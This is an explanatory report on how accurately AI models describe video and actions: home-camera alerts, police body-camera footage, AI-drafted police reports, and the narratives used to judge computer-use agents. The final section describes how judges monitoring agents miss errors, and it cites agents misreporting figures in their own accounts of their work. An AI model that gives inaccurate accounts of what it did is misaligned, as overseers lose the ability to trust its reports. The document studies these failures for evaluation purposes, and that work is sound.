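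The study does not cleanly separate errors of judgement from errors of description, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully explore what the models understood. In one video, annotators saw a visitor waiting at a door, but GPT-4's description and verdict both changed with the question. It described a person standing and reading some papers when asked about a crime, but when asked about the police, it described someone lingering suspiciously over what looked like another person's mail and recommended a call to the police.

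The wording also varied by neighbourhood. Gemini used "casing the property" more often in areas without a white majority, while GPT-4 mentioned delivery workers more often in mostly white ones. "Casing" attributes an intention that the frames may not show. This comparison did not control for what people in the videos were doing, so different footage could explain part of the difference. In a separate regression that controlled for activity, time of day and other factors, GPT-4 and Gemini recommended the police less often where more residents were white, although nobody had told the models where the videos came from.

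Jain and colleagues also cite Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), who found a clearer error of description. When models captioned AI-generated images, they were more likely to invent weapons and mention violence if the picture showed a Black man. Someone who called the police after reading such a caption might be making a reasonable decision based on false information.

To separate errors in description from errors in judgement, a researcher could give a model an accurate description written by a person and ask whether to call the police. A bad recommendation would point to the model's judgement. The researcher could also give the model's descriptions to people who had not seen the videos and ask them the same question. If they recommended needless calls and people who had watched the footage did not, the error would be in the descriptions.

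## Police body-worn video and the events it supports

A homeowner who doubts an alert can open the clip, but police body-worn cameras record so much video that nobody will ever watch most of it. A written description might be all that anyone sees of that footage.

### More footage than anyone can watch

*From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) reports that 814 officers made 48,281 recordings, totalling 12,212 hours, in London's year-long randomised trial of body-worn cameras. That is about 15 minutes per recording and 15 hours per officer. Officers in the trial reported that prosecutors and other investigators often could not view the footage. The Metropolitan Police then announced plans to buy around 20,000 cameras. If each camera recorded as much as an officer in the trial did, they would produce about 300,000 hours of video a year, and watching it all would take more than 170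 people working full time.

*What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?* reports that New York police officers record millions of videos of investigative encounters a year, and that monitoring covers only a small fraction of encounters. Most US departments discard recordings after 90 days unless an investigation needs them, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026). People mostly review footage after a complaint or a serious incident.

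If a model described all of a department's body-worn video, supervisors could use the descriptions to choose which recordings to watch. They would have a fair chance of discovering that a punch was invented, because a report of violence is a reason to watch the recording. But if a description left out a drawn gun, the department might delete the recording after 90 days without anyone having watched it.

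Many of the AI tools that police already use on body-worn video, including those that draft reports, analyse only the audio. At least three American evaluations of models that analyse the images appeared between May and September 2026, although Mustafa and Husain write that they know of no published ones.

### Twelve models on American footage

For *EgoPolice*, Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues (2026) collected 185 hours of public body-camera video from police departments in California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, D.C., and labelled officers' actions second by second. Thirty-three students reviewed clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute and marked whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. The researchers then tested 12 models. Princeton Engineering reports that on one-minute clips, the most accurate models were right about 77% of the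 time and the least accurate 11%.

The models classified clips and answered multiple-choice questions, so a wrong answer could mean that a model missed a handcuffing or reported one that didn't happen. Neither figure is therefore a hallucination rate or an omission rate. Both figures also average over all the actions. The researchers report that even the best models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, struggled to recognise "Weapon Out", one of the most serious actions.

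The models the researchers name (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaMA-VID) date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the models of late 2026. The results are also weak evidence for Princeton Engineering's statement that models have not substantially improved at analysing this kind of video. The researchers did not test the specialised products that police departments buy. Jihoon Chung, one of the lead researchers, said that even 95% accuracy would not be good enough for real use.

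### High accuracy with missing events

In *Visual Timelines of Police Encounters in Body-Worn Camera Footage*, Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, not VLMs, to label ten-second windows of video from Rochester, New York, based on how much the camera moved. People had labelled 428 windows from 15 incidents, 81% of them as routine and 24 (5.6%) as foot pursuits. The best version was right on 88.3% of the test windows, but no version detected any foot pursuits, much as the shop's hypothetical second system missed every attempt on the door handle despite a normal average. This may not be surprising, given how few examples the classifiers had to learn from.

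In the same footage, annotators could not tell the setting in 19% of the windows because of darkness, blur or something blocking the lens. The classifiers' most common mistake about the setting was to label such a window "outdoor".

The best evidence on written captions comes from *BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026), which scored accuracy and completeness separately. Four of the researchers work for Axon, which makes police body cameras. The team collected 359 one-minute clips from videos published by Chicago's police oversight agency and wrote down the major events in each. People judged what share of a caption's statements was correct. Two AI judges counted how many of the major events the caption included, and the table shows the average of their scores.

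| How the caption was made | Statements correct | Major events included |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, one pass | 86% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one pass | 86% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with follow-up questions from an untrained 4B model | 78% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its own follow-up questions | 89% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with follow-up questions from a trained 30B model | 86% | 64% |

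The two one-pass captioners were equally accurate, but one left out half of the major events and the other left out three-quarters. Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote captions and judged them, which could have biased the scores in its favour, but the other judge, DeepSeek V3.2, gave nearly the same scores.

In the last three rows, a language model wrote questions about the clip, Gemini answered them from the video, and a final step merged the answers into the caption. Asking good questions added some of the missing events to the captions, but poor questions made the captions less accurate and added none. Even the most complete captions left out more than a third of the major events.

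Merging can also make a claim sound more certain. In one example, Gemini answered that sounds and brief glimpses "imply" that several officers were present, but "imply" became "confirm" in the final caption. An estimate that a struggle lasted approximately 20 seconds became "an intense 20-second struggle". The missing "approximately" and the added "intense" could both matter in a dispute about whether an officer used too much force.

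### From a recording to a list of events

Mustafa and Husain tested newer models and checked whether the recordings supported each event the models reported. Their test set, UKBWV-27, has 27 published recordings from 16 UK police forces, totalling 118 minutes. Half are shorter than two and a half minutes, and the longest is almost 16 minutes. The reference list uses 16 event types, including Taser use, assaults on officers, handcuffing and restraint, and foot chases.

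Each recording goes through five stages:

1. The software takes one frame per second, along with the sound.
2. A model called ARC-Chapter divides the recording into chapters, which are the same for every system under test.
3. The system under test lists the events in each chapter with start and end times, and transcribes the speech. The general-purpose models also suggest an event type and say whether an officer or a member of the public did what to whom.
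4. GPT-5 assigns each event one of the 16 types, or marks it "unmapped", and settles who did what. It works from the text alone and may not add, remove or retime events.
5. A person checks the result against the footage. Mustafa and Husain propose this stage but did not test it.

Three of the systems are general models released in 2026 that accept video with sound: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and the open-weight Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. The fourth is the researchers' own hybrid, in which NarrativeBridge describes events from the frames, PAL transcribes the speech, and GPT-5 combines their outputs.

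Only NarrativeBridge proposes events, and GPT-5 may not add any, so the hybrid cannot turn a gunshot outside the frame into an event. The full hybrid had an event F1 of 63.1%, compared with 56.5% without PAL. Since the transcript could not add events or change their times, the gain presumably came from better labels.

### Why the unsupported-event rate says nothing about missed events

For each reported event, a judge model watches the recording and decides whether it supports the event. The unsupported-event rate is then

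U = unsupported events ÷ all reported events

This formula does not count missed events. Suppose a recording shows an officer stopping a car, the driver running away, the officer firing a Taser and the officer handcuffing the driver. One system reports only the stop and the handcuffing. Another reports all four events and adds an assault on the officer that did not happen.

| | Unsupported-event rate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
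|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports two real events | 0% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Reports four real events and one invented | 20% | 80% | 100% | 89% |

The system that added no unsupported events left out the Taser. The other system has a higher F1 score, but it included an unsupported claim that the driver committed a crime. F1 counts all events equally, so it doesn't show which error is worse.

A refusal has a similar effect. If a model declines to describe a violent clip, its unsupported-event rate doesn't rise because it reports no events, but every event in the clip counts as missed.

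In UKBWV-27, F1 comes from a comparison with the reference list. A reported event matches a reference event if both have the same type and their times overlap enough:

overlap = seconds in both intervals ÷ seconds in either interval ≥ 0.3

Each event can match only one other, so an event can be supported by the footage and still fail to match, for example because GPT-5 gave it the wrong type. The precision used in F1 is therefore not simply 100% minus the unsupported-event rate, unlike in the simple example.

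Recall also can't be calculated from F1 alone. The best pipeline's F1 of 63.1% is consistent with finding anywhere from 46% to 100% of the events, depending on how many of its reports matched one. Mustafa and Husain publish neither precision nor recall, and they list the lack of results by event type among the study's limitations, so the paper doesn't show how often a pipeline missed the use of a Taser. Even with those results, the sample would be too small to measure this well, since Taser use occurs in four recordings and firearms incidents in two.

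### Results for the four pipelines

The table shows the results on all 27 recordings. The paper does not state how many events each pipeline reported, which is the denominator of its unsupported-event rate.

| Pipeline | Unsupported events | Utterances without the right speaker | Word errors in transcript | Event F1 | Mean overlap of matched events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 13.6% | 27.7% | 5.7% | 63.1% | 0.44 |
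| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 30.8% | 7.9% | 60.6% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% | 36.2% | 12.5% | 52.0% | 0.41 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% | 47.6% | 13.7% | 49.7% | 0.38 |

Between about one in seven and three in ten reported events lacked support. The prompt for the three general models included an instruction to report uncertainty and not to "invent events to make the narrative complete". We can't tell whether this instruction helped, because there was no run without it.

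Not all of these events were made up. The judge's instructions also counted an event as unsupported if it had the wrong person or time, included one unsupported detail, or was too unclear to verify. In a sample that people checked, 15 of the 25 events in this category were plainly unsupported, five were partly right and five were too uncertain to decide. The instructions also required the judge to reject duplicates, but it was given only one event at a time, so it could not recognise them.

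Error rates are higher for identifying speakers. Each pipeline had to assign every utterance to an officer, a member of the public or someone else, and an utterance it failed to transcribe also counted as an error. The hybrid pipeline got most of the words right but failed to assign 27.7% of utterances to the right speaker. Body-worn video makes this hard because the officer wearing the camera is usually out of the picture. Mistakes can change the meaning of an encounter, since someone who reads "Get off me" in a transcript needs to know who said it to work out who was holding whom.

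The event times are only approximate. If a system reports a ten-second struggle four seconds late, the reported and actual times share 6 of 14 seconds, an overlap of 0.43, which is close to the hybrid's average for matched events. An error of that size would rarely stop a reviewer from finding the struggle, but it could matter in determining whether an officer fired a Taser before or after a suspect dropped a knife.

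### Long and noisy recordings

Event F1 was lower on longer recordings and on those with a lot of shouting or crowd noise.

| Event F1 | Hybrid | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 minutes (8 recordings) | 68.3% | 64.8% | 57.2% | 53.6% |
| 2 to 5 minutes (12) | 58.9% | 50.4% | 42.1% | 40.8% |
| Over 5 minutes (7) | 53.0% | 52.1% | 40.3% | 38.4% |
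| Mostly shouting or crowd noise (3) | 49.7% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 37.8% |

Scores were 12.7 to 16.9 points lower for the group with the longest recordings than for the group with the shortest. The software cut anything longer than two minutes into two-minute windows and merged the results, so the amount of video in a single request doesn't explain the drop. Errors in merging may have contributed, or the longer recordings may show more complicated incidents.

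The division into chapters could also cause some of the misses. A reported event must fit within one chapter, so if a long restraint runs evenly through four chapters, no single report can overlap with more than a quarter of it. That is below the 0.3 threshold, so the restraint would count as missed however well the system described it.

The result for noisy recordings is worrying because crowds and shouting are typical of protests and fights, when people are especially likely to dispute what the police did. But the result comes from three recordings, and the groups overlap, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

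The overall scores depend on how they are averaged. The overall F1 weights recordings by how they were released (as pure body-camera video, with a broadcaster's overlays, or mixed with other sources). Averaging the three length groups by number of recordings instead lowers Gemini's score from 60.6% to 55.1% and the hybrid's from 63.1% to 60.2%.

### A small sample and model-written labels

Mustafa and Husain call UKBWV-27 a pilot and warn against treating its results as estimates of performance in real police work. News outlets published 24 of the 27 recordings, so the set contains many stabbings, murder arrests and disputed uses of force, and few routine encounters. Because the recordings and the news stories about them are public, a model's training data may also have covered an incident, and its description may rely partly on that data instead of the video.

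The reference list has only 53 events, according to the paper's datasheet, although its table of event types by recording implies at least 55. If a pipeline reports about as many events as the list contains, one extra match raises F1 by roughly two points, so the hybrid's 2.5-point lead over Gemini could be due to one or two events. The researchers also ran each pipeline only once, used these recordings when designing the prompts, and were testing their own system against the others. The ranking of the top two is therefore not reliable, though these problems don't show that the hybrid's result is wrong.

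The reference labels are a bigger problem for measuring omissions. Two AI models, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 and MiMo-V2.5, proposed the events, and two people then corrected the proposals against the video and sound. Any event that both the models and the annotators overlooked is not on the reference list, so no pipeline loses credit for missing it. Mustafa and Husain acknowledge this risk but do not report how many events the annotators added or changed. The unsupported-event rate avoids the problem because the judge checks each event against the recording, not the list.

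That rate depends instead on the judge, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. To validate the judge, two people labeled 100 reported events, 25 from each pipeline, without knowing which model had produced each event or what the judge had decided.

| | People: supported | People: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: supported | 72 | 1 |
| Judge: unsupported | 3 | 24 |

The judge agreed with people on 96 of the 100 events. It accepted one of the 25 unsupported events, or 4%, but with so few examples the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 19.5%. An auditor can correct a rate for a judge's mistakes only if they know fairly well how often it makes them.

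The sample also can't be used to confirm the ranking of the pipelines. It was chosen to include both supported and unsupported events, and human labelers marked six or seven events from each pipeline as unsupported. The difference between 13.6% for the hybrid and 29.5% for Nemotron comes entirely from the judge, which nobody validated separately for each model. If the judge accepted the hybrid's style of description more readily, 25 events per pipeline would probably be too few to show it.

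Even a perfect judge would establish only what the recording shows. In two of the recordings, officers at the scene of a stabbing restrain a man who turns out to be the victim. The annotators labelled him as a victim mistaken for a suspect only once the footage makes this clear. Before that, the correct label is restraint. A description of the first minute could therefore be fully supported by the footage and still mislead a reader about who had done what.

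### Checking every output before use

Mustafa and Husain propose two readiness levels for police AI. At the "Assistive" level, a person checks an output before relying on it, and at the "Verify" level, a person checks every output they use against the source. They place their tool for matching photographs of seized knives with a catalogue at the Assistive level, because an analyst can compare the knife with the suggested match. They place everything a model writes about body-worn video at the Verify level, and say these outputs should not inform arrests, use-of-force reviews, disciplinary findings or conclusions about evidence without independent human and legal review.

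These minimum requirements are sensible given the error rates, but nobody has tested them as a workflow. Every pipeline processed a minute of footage in under 39 seconds, which is faster than watching it, but that time excludes human checking. Mustafa and Husain did not measure how long checking takes or how many errors reviewers catch. Software could do some of the checking. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks at a stretch of footage again before citing it.

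The Verify level also applies only to what the model reported, so it would catch the invented assault but not the missing Taser. Mustafa and Husain suggest using the outputs to jump to a search, an arrest or a use of force, but reviewers could not jump to an event the model missed. To find missed events, a police force would also need people to watch a random sample of recordings in full, including ones in which the model reported nothing of interest.

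## AI-drafted police reports and what human reviewers catch

Many American police departments already use AI to draft reports from body-camera recordings. The best-known product, Axon's Draft One, uses only the audio, so its errors don't show how well models describe video. It is relevant here because people review its drafts. An officer reads, corrects and signs the draft, and a supervisor may then approve or reject the report. A home camera's alert reaches the owner without such review.

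### From audio to a signed report

Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) describe in *No Man's Hand* how Axon's Draft One worked when they tested it with police in Manchester, New Hampshire. The software transcribes the audio, and the officer enters basic facts such as the type of crime and whether anyone was arrested. The software sends all this to a language model (then ChatGPT 4) with written instructions that Axon does not publish. The model returns a narrative in the usual format of a police report. The officer edits it, acknowledges that AI produced the draft and confirms under oath that the report is accurate. Officers who piloted Draft One in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10% of the narrative themselves, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026).

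The transcript leaves out anything that nobody says aloud. If an officer silently watches a man try the shop's door handle, the software can't include it in the report. The Manchester officers' training therefore encouraged them to describe their actions and observations aloud and to record a spoken summary. Officers still have to add whatever they forgot to say. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, argues in RTI International's podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that unspoken details, which may include a suspect sweating or looking around, often matter more than the words, especially when someone is lying.

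### A frog and a threat

In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, received an AI-generated report that said an officer had turned into a frog. The body camera had picked up dialogue from the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing at the scene. "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports," Sergeant Rick Keel told the television station FOX 13, as quoted in Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (January 2026). The department was testing two products, and Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* (2026) attributes the error to Draft One.

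Keel's remark suggests that somebody noticed the sentence while reading the report. A reader could tell without checking a recording that the officer had not become a frog. But if the film had been a crime drama, the same mistake could have put a threat or a confession into the report, and it might have looked ordinary. According to the American Civil Liberties Union of Oregon, customers have reported that Axon's product does worse in loud places and when it picks up unrelated talk, such as radio chatter.

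Fradella and White cite an October 2026 ABC News report on an Australian police test in which Draft One made a plausible error. The tool wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats" against a woman's life, but in the body-camera footage the woman said there were "no threats or anything like that". An officer found the contradiction because the police were testing the tool on a past case and checked the footage.

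A supervisor who read only the report would have had no reason to question the threat. The officer who attended might have remembered the woman's answer, or might have read past the sentence because threats are common in such cases. The error could then have influenced the outcome without anyone testing it in court. Fradella and White point out that nearly all criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, so the police report is often the main account used to resolve a case.

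Draft One has a feature that tests whether officers read their drafts by inserting silly sentences that they have to remove. According to a passage quoted by Techdirt, Axon's chief executive said in a video that most agencies were choosing not to turn it on. Even where it is on, an officer who skims can spot a silly sentence and still miss an invented threat. A better test would plant believable errors, such as a reversed answer or a wrong name, and block submission until the officer removed them.

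### Time saved and time spent checking

Careful checking takes time, so the review that vendors rely on for accuracy conflicts with the speed they advertise. Axon's publicity for the launch of Draft One quoted an officer who said that colleagues spent 82% less time on reports. In the Manchester trial, which tested this claim, Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then measured how long each of 755 reports took from creation to submission.

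The trial found no significant difference in the time reports took. In the main analysis, reports by the AI group took an average of 29.7 minutes less, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. Some reports stayed open for a very long time, which made the average unstable. An analysis on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of those reports, gives a range from about 20% less time to 20% more. The trial therefore rules out a saving close to 82%, but not a small one. It covered one department, and the measured time included data entry that Draft One did not do.

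Other results on time savings vary. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, according to KQED. Some of that difference may come from officers using the tool for simpler incidents, unless the department assigned it at random. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months. According to the EFF, a digital rights group, their deputy chief said the time officers spent reviewing reports had cut into the savings.

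Officers' impressions of the tool are unreliable. Ian Adams, who led the trial in Manchester, told RTI International that about half of the officers who used the tool there said it had saved them time. Officers may be just as unreliable in judging how carefully they checked a draft, but the trial did not measure that.

In Lafayette, officers testing Form One, a newer Axon product that fills in forms, found errors in names and number plates, even when these were clearly stated in the footage. Such details should be among the easiest to check, but one officer said that because of the corrections, a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes, according to a Forbes article quoted by Techdirt.

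### What supervisors noticed

A second experiment led by Adams tested the next stage of review, by supervisors. In it, 92 police supervisors, who had been approving reports for an average of 21.8 years, made 354 evaluations of a selection of 80 reports from a randomised trial. Officers had used Draft One for 20 of the reports, according to the ACLU of Oregon. The supervisors did not know which ones.

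Reviewers did no better than chance when asked to pick out the AI-assisted reports. They were equally strict with both groups, approving about 22% of the reports in each. But they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, and the estimated difference would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

That difference is suggestive but not strong evidence. If AI had no effect, a gap of that size on one rating would appear by chance about 4% of the time. The supervisors gave six ratings, so the chance of at least one such gap would be about 21% if the ratings were independent. All six ratings were lower for the AI-assisted reports, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several ratings. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed, not how many of its statements the recording contradicted.

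Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect from a tool that has only a transcript, yet they approved them just as often. The ACLU of Oregon takes the result as a sign that polished AI writing does not fool experienced police managers, but the equal approval rates count against that reading, because noticing a weakness did not lead supervisors to send more reports back.

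Axon's own double-blind study was more favourable. Adams and colleagues report that, according to the company, Draft One improved terminology and coherence and left completeness, neutrality and objectivity about the same. Axon (2024) also says it found no statistically significant racial difference in mistakes, omissions or incriminating words, but the study may have been too small to detect one. The ACLU (2024) had raised one possible cause of such a difference, since studies have found that speech recognition is much less accurate for African American Vernacular English.

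None of these experiments compared signed reports with the recordings to count the false statements officers left in, so they don't show what share of AI errors remain after review.

### How a draft can change an officer's memory

The officer's main advantage as a reviewer is having been at the scene. The ACLU argues that reading an AI draft undermines this advantage because the officer may come to remember the draft's version of events. The ACLU of Oregon calls this memory contamination a problem that is "not even theoretically solvable".

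In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report of it, which was either accurate or contained false details, and then took memory tests. The false details significantly impaired participants' memory and changed how they perceived the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

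Two safeguards reduced the damage: actively looking for errors in the report and watching the body-camera footage. Spearing and colleagues call them "largely effective" in the journal abstract, but in a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), they call the protection "partial". The participants had only read about the incident. An officer who was there may remember it better, but may also confuse it with similar calls from the same week.

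Adams told RTI International that having officers review a draft instead of writing the report is very likely to reduce their recall, which matters even when the draft is accurate, because an officer may have to testify a year later. Quinn worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. He says people check a new tool closely at first, then grow comfortable and stop. The worst outcome he imagines is an officer disowning a report on the witness stand because "the AI wrote that".

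Neither of them wants police to give up the tools. Adams suggests that officers start with their own notes or a spoken account, have the model turn these into prose, and then edit every sentence. This would also help with the memory problem, because officers would record their own account before seeing the AI's version. This method would probably save less time than editing a finished draft.

### Products left out of the report

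Writing for the ACLU, Stanley (2026) raises a different concern in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, that a vendor may benefit from what a report leaves out. Axon sells Draft One as well as Tasers, drones and licence plate readers, so it has an interest in how reports describe their use. Its competitor Motorola Solutions also sells surveillance products and an AI report writer.

Stanley's best evidence is a training slideshow from Vigilant Solutions, a maker of licence plate readers that Motorola bought in 2019. In it, the company told officers that if they could leave the equipment out of a report, "that is what is recommended". The slideshow doesn't show that anyone has built a preference for such omissions into an AI model, and Stanley doubts that any company is doing so yet.

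Such a preference would be hard to detect. One missing Taser is weak evidence, because a tool that works from audio could omit a Taser that nobody mentioned. An auditor would have to compare many drafts with their recordings to see whether the vendor's products were omitted more often than other things of equal importance. It would also help to see the vendor's instructions to the model. Adams has called for vendors to disclose them, since they shape a legal document that neither the officer nor the department can fully trace.

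### Disclosure, signatures and first drafts

Axon answers most of these objections by saying that the officer remains responsible. In a statement published in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, the company said that a human officer must edit, review and approve every report. It also defended saving only the final version by saying that police have long done the same with reports they write themselves. The comparison is imperfect because the officer wrote both the discarded drafts and the final version of an ordinary report. The EFF reviewed Draft One records and found that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report came from the AI.

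Two states have led the way on disclosure. Utah was the only one that required police to disclose AI drafting until California followed in October 2025, according to Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI written police reports*. The California law goes further than disclosure. Under State of California's *California SB 524*, which added section 13663 to the state's Penal Code, every police agency must have a policy with these requirements for the final report:

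- It must name each AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote the report "either fully or in part".
- The officer must sign it to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.

The agency must also keep the first draft, which the law defines as the initial text produced solely by AI, for as long as it keeps the final report. An audit trail must identify who used the AI and which footage it used. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, so a defence lawyer could not simply present the frog as the officer's own words.

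The disclosure alerts a reader to possible AI errors but does not show where they are. The officer's signature shows that they accepted responsibility for the report, whether or not they read it closely. A saved AI draft is more useful because a later reader can compare it with the signed report and the recording. The table applies this to the Australian example and to a hypothetical case in which an officer saw a knife but did not mention it aloud.

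| Recording | First draft | Signed report | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman denies any threats | Threats | Threats | The AI made the error and the officer left it in |
| Woman denies any threats | Threats | No threats | The officer corrected the AI |
| Woman denies any threats | No threats | Threats | The error entered during editing |
| Knife visible, nobody mentions it | No knife | Knife | The officer added something the AI missed |

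An agency that kept enough first drafts could measure what share of the AI's errors its officers catch. If an auditor found 40 false statements in 100 first drafts and 10 of them remained in the signed reports, the officers would have caught 75% of the errors. With only the signed reports, the auditor would find the 10 but could not tell whether the officers had removed 30 others or none.

This comparison depends on access to the draft and the recording. SB 524 requires agencies to keep the draft but does not specify who may see it. The audit trail must identify the footage, but the section does not require the agency to keep the footage. If a department deletes the video before anyone questions the report, the draft will still show what the officer changed, but a reader may no longer be able to check whether the woman mentioned any threats.

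## Written accounts of what a computer-use agent did

A computer-use agent is a model that operates software by reading screens and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Often nobody watches it work, whereas an officer who corrects an AI-drafted report was at the scene. The ordered record of the agent's screenshots and actions on a task is called a trajectory. Other models increasingly turn trajectories into text, and a person or another model judges the agent from that text.

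### Why the screenshots become text

Most of a trajectory is repetition. An agent filling in a form produces a screenshot after every click, and consecutive screenshots may differ by a single ticked box. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt each task up to ten times and a judge pick the best run. A run could last 100 steps, so one task could produce 1,000 screenshots.

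In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) call important mistakes in desktop software "visually tiny". For example, an agent may put two entries in one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells, or format the wrong selection. On 120 finished tasks, a judge that used the agent's log to choose which screenshots to examine matched people's verdicts on 95, while scripts that read the application's state directly matched them on 113.

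In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compare the task of a judge that receives every screenshot at once to finding a needle in a haystack. A judge that receives only the last few screenshots may miss the evidence. *EVIDENT* (2026) describes a similar dilemma, in which shrinking the images loses detail and splitting the run into short windows loses context. With one sentence per step, a whole run fits easily into a single request. Comparing ten runs this way cost Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues about three cents per task, not counting the cost of generating the sentences.

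### One sentence per step

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call their written account of an agent's actions a behaviour narrative. For each step, a VLM receives the screenshot before the action, the action itself and the screenshot after it, and writes what changed. An agent's click on Save can miss without the agent detecting it, so for pointer actions the software marks the intended click location on the first screenshot and adds an enlarged crop of the area around the pointer after the action. It also waits three seconds before taking the second screenshot, in case the page is slow to respond.

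The judge then receives

(s₀, φ₁, φ₂, … φₙ, sₙ)

where s₀ and sₙ are the first and last screenshots of a run with n steps, and each φ is the account of one step, limited to changes that matter to the task. The judge never receives the screenshots in between. It compares the narratives of all the runs in a single multiple-choice question, and its prompt tells it to cite the facts behind its choice. Citing facts raised the success rate by about one percentage point.

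The main test was OSWorld, a set of 361 tasks on a Linux desktop with scripts that check the result. On average, a single run with GPT-5 Mini completed 49.8% of the tasks. The table shows how often the judge's choice succeeded when it picked one of ten runs.

| What the judge received for each run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Screenshots only | 56.0% |
| A summary of three to six sentences | 55.0% |
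| A separate caption for each screenshot | 56.8% |
| A behaviour narrative | 60.2% |

The narratives' lead over captions is about 12 tasks. It makes sense that describing changes works better than describing screens, because two captions of a settings window may be identical even though the agent ticked a box in between.

The comparison with screenshots is less informative because the judge saw few of them. It could take only 50 images in total, so it received five evenly spaced screenshots from each run, or about one in eight for a run of 40 steps. The narratives did better than this sparse sample, but they might not do better than the full recording.

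The method also does less than a monitor usually needs, because the judge only picks the best of several runs, and the best may still be a failure. The runs also have to start from the same state, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that they can interfere with each other through shared services such as email and shopping carts. In real use there is normally only one run and one account of it. An agent can't, for example, send a customer the same email ten times so that a judge can pick the best one.

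### The judge's errors on 159 tasks

When GPT-5 produced the ten runs, the choice of run mattered on 159 tasks, which each had at least one success and one failure. The judge picked a run that passed OSWorld's script on 78.4% of these tasks. A random pick would have passed about 62% of the time, based on the average success rates over all 361 tasks (62.6% for a single run and 69.9% with the judge).

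People then inspected the 35 tasks on which the script had failed the judge's choice. They decided that the chosen run was acceptable in 23 of them, since OSWorld's scripts often recognise only one way of completing a task. That left 12 errors and a reported accuracy of 92.8%. (The counts themselves give 78.0% and 92.5%.)

The review covered only the judge's apparent mistakes, so it could only raise the score. Scripts can also pass a run that a person would fail. If that had happened in six of the other 124 tasks, the accuracy would be 141 out of 159, or 88.7%, so 92.8% is best treated as an upper limit. That figure also excludes the tasks that every run failed. Over all 361 tasks, the chosen run succeeded 76.3% of the time by the human count, so almost a quarter of the chosen narratives described a failed run.

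Eight of the 12 errors came from hallucinations in the narratives. In one, a user had asked for a photo with more vibrant colours. The screen showed a vibrance setting of −17.0, which makes colours duller, but the narrative gave it as 17.0. The enlarged crop did little to help with such small details. Rosset and colleagues found similar errors in text that agents wrote about their own work. One agent copied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron", and another reported an improvement of 6.2% from a page that gave 2.8%. Their system looks for such errors by scoring each run twice, once from the text alone and once with the screenshots, and comparing the results.

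The 5% figure (eight errors in 159 tasks) counts only the hallucinations that led the judge to a wrong choice. It excludes false sentences in narratives of runs that lost anyway or deserved to win, so it is not the hallucination rate of the narratives.

Another experiment varied which models wrote and judged the narratives. It used ten runs per task by Qwen3-VL-30B, a smaller open-weight model, whose runs succeeded 33.3% of the time on average.

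| Tasks completed by the chosen run | Qwen3 judges | GPT-5 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 writes the narratives | 40.9% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 writes the narratives | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Replacing the judge added 6.8 to 8.5 points, and replacing the writer added 2.1 to 3.8. An operator who can afford the stronger model for only one of the two jobs should probably use it as the judge, at least for choosing between runs. The smaller gain from a better writer doesn't mean the narratives had few errors, since GPT-5 may misread small text too.

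### Why the judge preferred runs with more to describe

The other four errors involved handoffs between agents. The main agent, which clicks and types, can pass work to a coding agent that edits files by running programs in the background. One task was to hide the spreadsheet rows containing "N/A". In one run, the coding agent hid them, and the main agent checked the result and stopped. In another, the main agent didn't recognise the coding agent's change, concluded that the code had failed and carried on by hand. The judge picked the second run.

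In these cases, the main agent could overwrite correct work and turn a success into a failure. In the failed run, each click or menu added another plausible sentence about hiding rows to the narrative, while the successful run did nearly everything in one step. The narrative describes changes on the screen, so it may miss edits made in the background. According to the main agent's instructions, an open application may not show edits to a file until someone closes and reopens it.

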